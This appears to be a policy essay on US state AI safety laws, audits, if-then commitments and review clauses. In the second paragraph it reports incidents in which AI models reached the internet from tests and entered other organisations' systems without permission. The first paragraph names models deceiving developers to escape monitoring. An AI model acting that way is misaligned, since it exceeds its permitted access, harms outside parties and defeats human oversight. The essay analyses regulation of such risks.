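California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers disasters. It includes deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

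This leaves out most near misses, which are like damaged seals on a shuttle that landed safely. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. No one has reported that these incidents caused harm on the scale that triggers SB 53's reporting requirement, so the companies probably did not have to report them under that law.

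A year without reports will therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a reportable incident in a year and a safe model has none. An official who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous should lower that estimate to only about 29% after a year without reports. A single report would be strong evidence of danger, but it might come after people had died.

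California could widen the definition to include unauthorised access to outside systems, even if no one is harmed. Too broad a definition would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, but officials could test the wider definition for a year and count the reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* already invites the public to submit reports, which could help show what companies leave out.

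### What auditors can and cannot find

The California and New York laws rely on companies to describe their own conduct. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates sought compulsory audits in both states without success. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will be the first state law to require such audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure to verification.

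From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Officials will learn whether a company followed its own rules, which they now have to take on trust, but not necessarily whether those rules were good. A company that promised only a weak test for biological risk could pass the audit by running that test.

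Under the law, companies also hire their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund and faced spot checks. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois could copy this arrangement, although it would have little choice about whom to assign if there were only a few qualified AI auditors in the state.

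The delay until 2028 gives auditors time to develop methods and hire staff, but the information will arrive late. Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026) gives 1 January 2029 as the deadline for the state's first annual report on incidents and safety developments. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double about seven times between December 2026 and that deadline.

Audits would come sooner under the White House accord, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed to put internal controls on their most advanced models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the controls work, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. The auditor is supposed to judge whether the controls are effective, which is broader than checking compliance.

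The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The White House said the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

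The auditors will report to that committee, and the published deadlines don't include one for giving their findings to officials. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message to the companies as an invitation to press ahead and police themselves. The accord's signatories accept that its measures might become law. Until then, the government could make the accord much more useful by asking for copies of the auditors' reports.

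### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise, made in advance, to take a certain measure if a certain finding is made. For example, a company might promise that if a model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, it will release the model only with safeguards that determined attackers cannot get past. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. If it never arrives, the company has only had to write a plan and run some tests. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues called for a version of this, a plan that matches discoveries to responses.

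Some people would let companies write their own commitments, and others want governments to set them. The essay in Transformer favours a compromise in which the law requires companies to write and keep commitments but does not dictate the content, because nobody yet knows enough about which capabilities to look for. It warns against waiting until a model crosses a threshold to start legislating, because legislation might take another 24 months. Time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time at the pace of late 2026.

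SB 53 follows this middle course. Developers choose their own thresholds, and the law requires them to comply with what they have published. They can change the thresholds, and so could raise one they are close to reaching, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The most serious objection to triggers is that they depend on the same flawed tests as everything else, so if a test misses a dangerous capability, the safeguard never starts. Officials could partly address this by setting the trigger below the level they fear. Suppose they want a rule to apply to models with a true time horizon of 40 hours, and the measurements are as uncertain as METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in the earlier calculation, counting both noise and possible bias. To catch 95% of such models, they would have to set the trigger at a measured horizon of about seven hours. If time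 horizons double every 3.6 months, the rule would take effect about nine months earlier than with a perfect test.

Unnecessary filtering may be acceptable for nine months, but an unnecessary ban might not be. A safety margin also cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Developers avoided part of this problem in 2025 by adding biological safeguards because they could not rule out the danger. When being unable to rule out danger triggers safeguards, a poor test leads to more caution, which gives companies a reason to pay for a better one.

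### Sunset clauses and reviews

Rules based on weak evidence should be easy to correct. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A review clause requires someone to reconsider the rule, which stays in force in the meantime. California chose a review, in which the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. Starting in 2027, the department must advise legislators on how to redefine the law's scope, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

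Critics say that temporary rules tend to become permanent. Parliament revived Britain's income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and the tax still expires every year and Parliament still renews it. But some sunset clauses do end the rules they apply to. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Congress didn't renew the ban, so it ended in 2004, even though researchers had not settled whether it had saved lives.

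An expiry date keeps an unneeded safeguard from staying in place through inaction, but it can also let a needed one lapse. In the earlier example of a provisional safeguard with only running costs, the average cost rose from 15.2 to 17.6 if officials failed to drop the safeguard half the time after a reassuring study. If the safeguard instead expires by default, and officials fail to renew it half the time after an alarming study, the average cost rises to about 21.4, which is more than the 20 for adding a permanent safeguard at the start.

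Expiry is therefore a poor default for a cheap safeguard against a severe harm. It suits expensive rules and reporting duties that may turn out to be useless, since losing them by accident does less damage. A compulsory review with a published conclusion is better for safeguards, ideally with an official who can relax the rule without a new law.

Reviews also work better if legislators decide beforehand what would change their minds. The following findings would be reasonable grounds for changing the current rules:

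| Rule | Reason to tighten it | Reason to relax it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk summaries under SB 53 | Outsiders find serious risks that companies left out | Several years of summaries have changed no decision | California's legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Incident reports | Serious near misses become public that no company had to report | Officials receive so many minor reports that they overlook serious ones | Each state's legislature |
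| Audits in Illinois | A company passes its audit, then has an incident that its framework should have prevented | Independent spot checks keep confirming that companies comply | Illinois's legislature |
| Controls under the accord | An auditor finds that controls fail | Tests show that a control prevents nothing | The companies and their boards |
| If-then commitments | A new model crosses the threshold, or a test turns out to miss dangerous models | A good trial shows that models above the threshold give attackers no real help | The developer, which must justify the change publicly |

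Companies make the decision in the last two rows, although they have the most to gain from relaxing the rules. Governments have kept control mainly over reporting duties.

### Do these rules favour large companies?

Regulation often costs small companies proportionally more than large ones. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a company earning $500 million but only 0.01% from one earning $50 billion. A large developer might welcome rules that its smaller competitors can hardly afford.

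The state laws largely avoid this by reserving the heaviest duties for companies above the $500 million threshold. Casper and colleagues add that the leading developers had already promised to do much of what these rules require. The three state laws are also so similar that they amount to a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so companies do not have to satisfy three different systems.

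But exempting small companies leaves a gap in the evidence. Newsom warned in 2024 that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, and legislators conceded in SB 53 that such models might need another law. A company below the revenue threshold must still report critical incidents if it trains a model with enough computing power, but it doesn't have to publish its risk assessments. Officials could pay researchers to test these companies' models, which would close some of the gap without burdening the companies.

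Companies also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The reply is fair as long as legislators read the evidence correctly, but Budd's press releases about the MIT class show that they sometimes don't. An agency that collects companies' reports should therefore also publish its own assessment of how much the reports prove.

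The penalties may be too small to matter to the largest companies. In Illinois, the fine can be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the threshold, and a far smaller share for the market leaders. A company might prefer paying the fine to making a disclosure that could lose it a large customer or delay a share sale.
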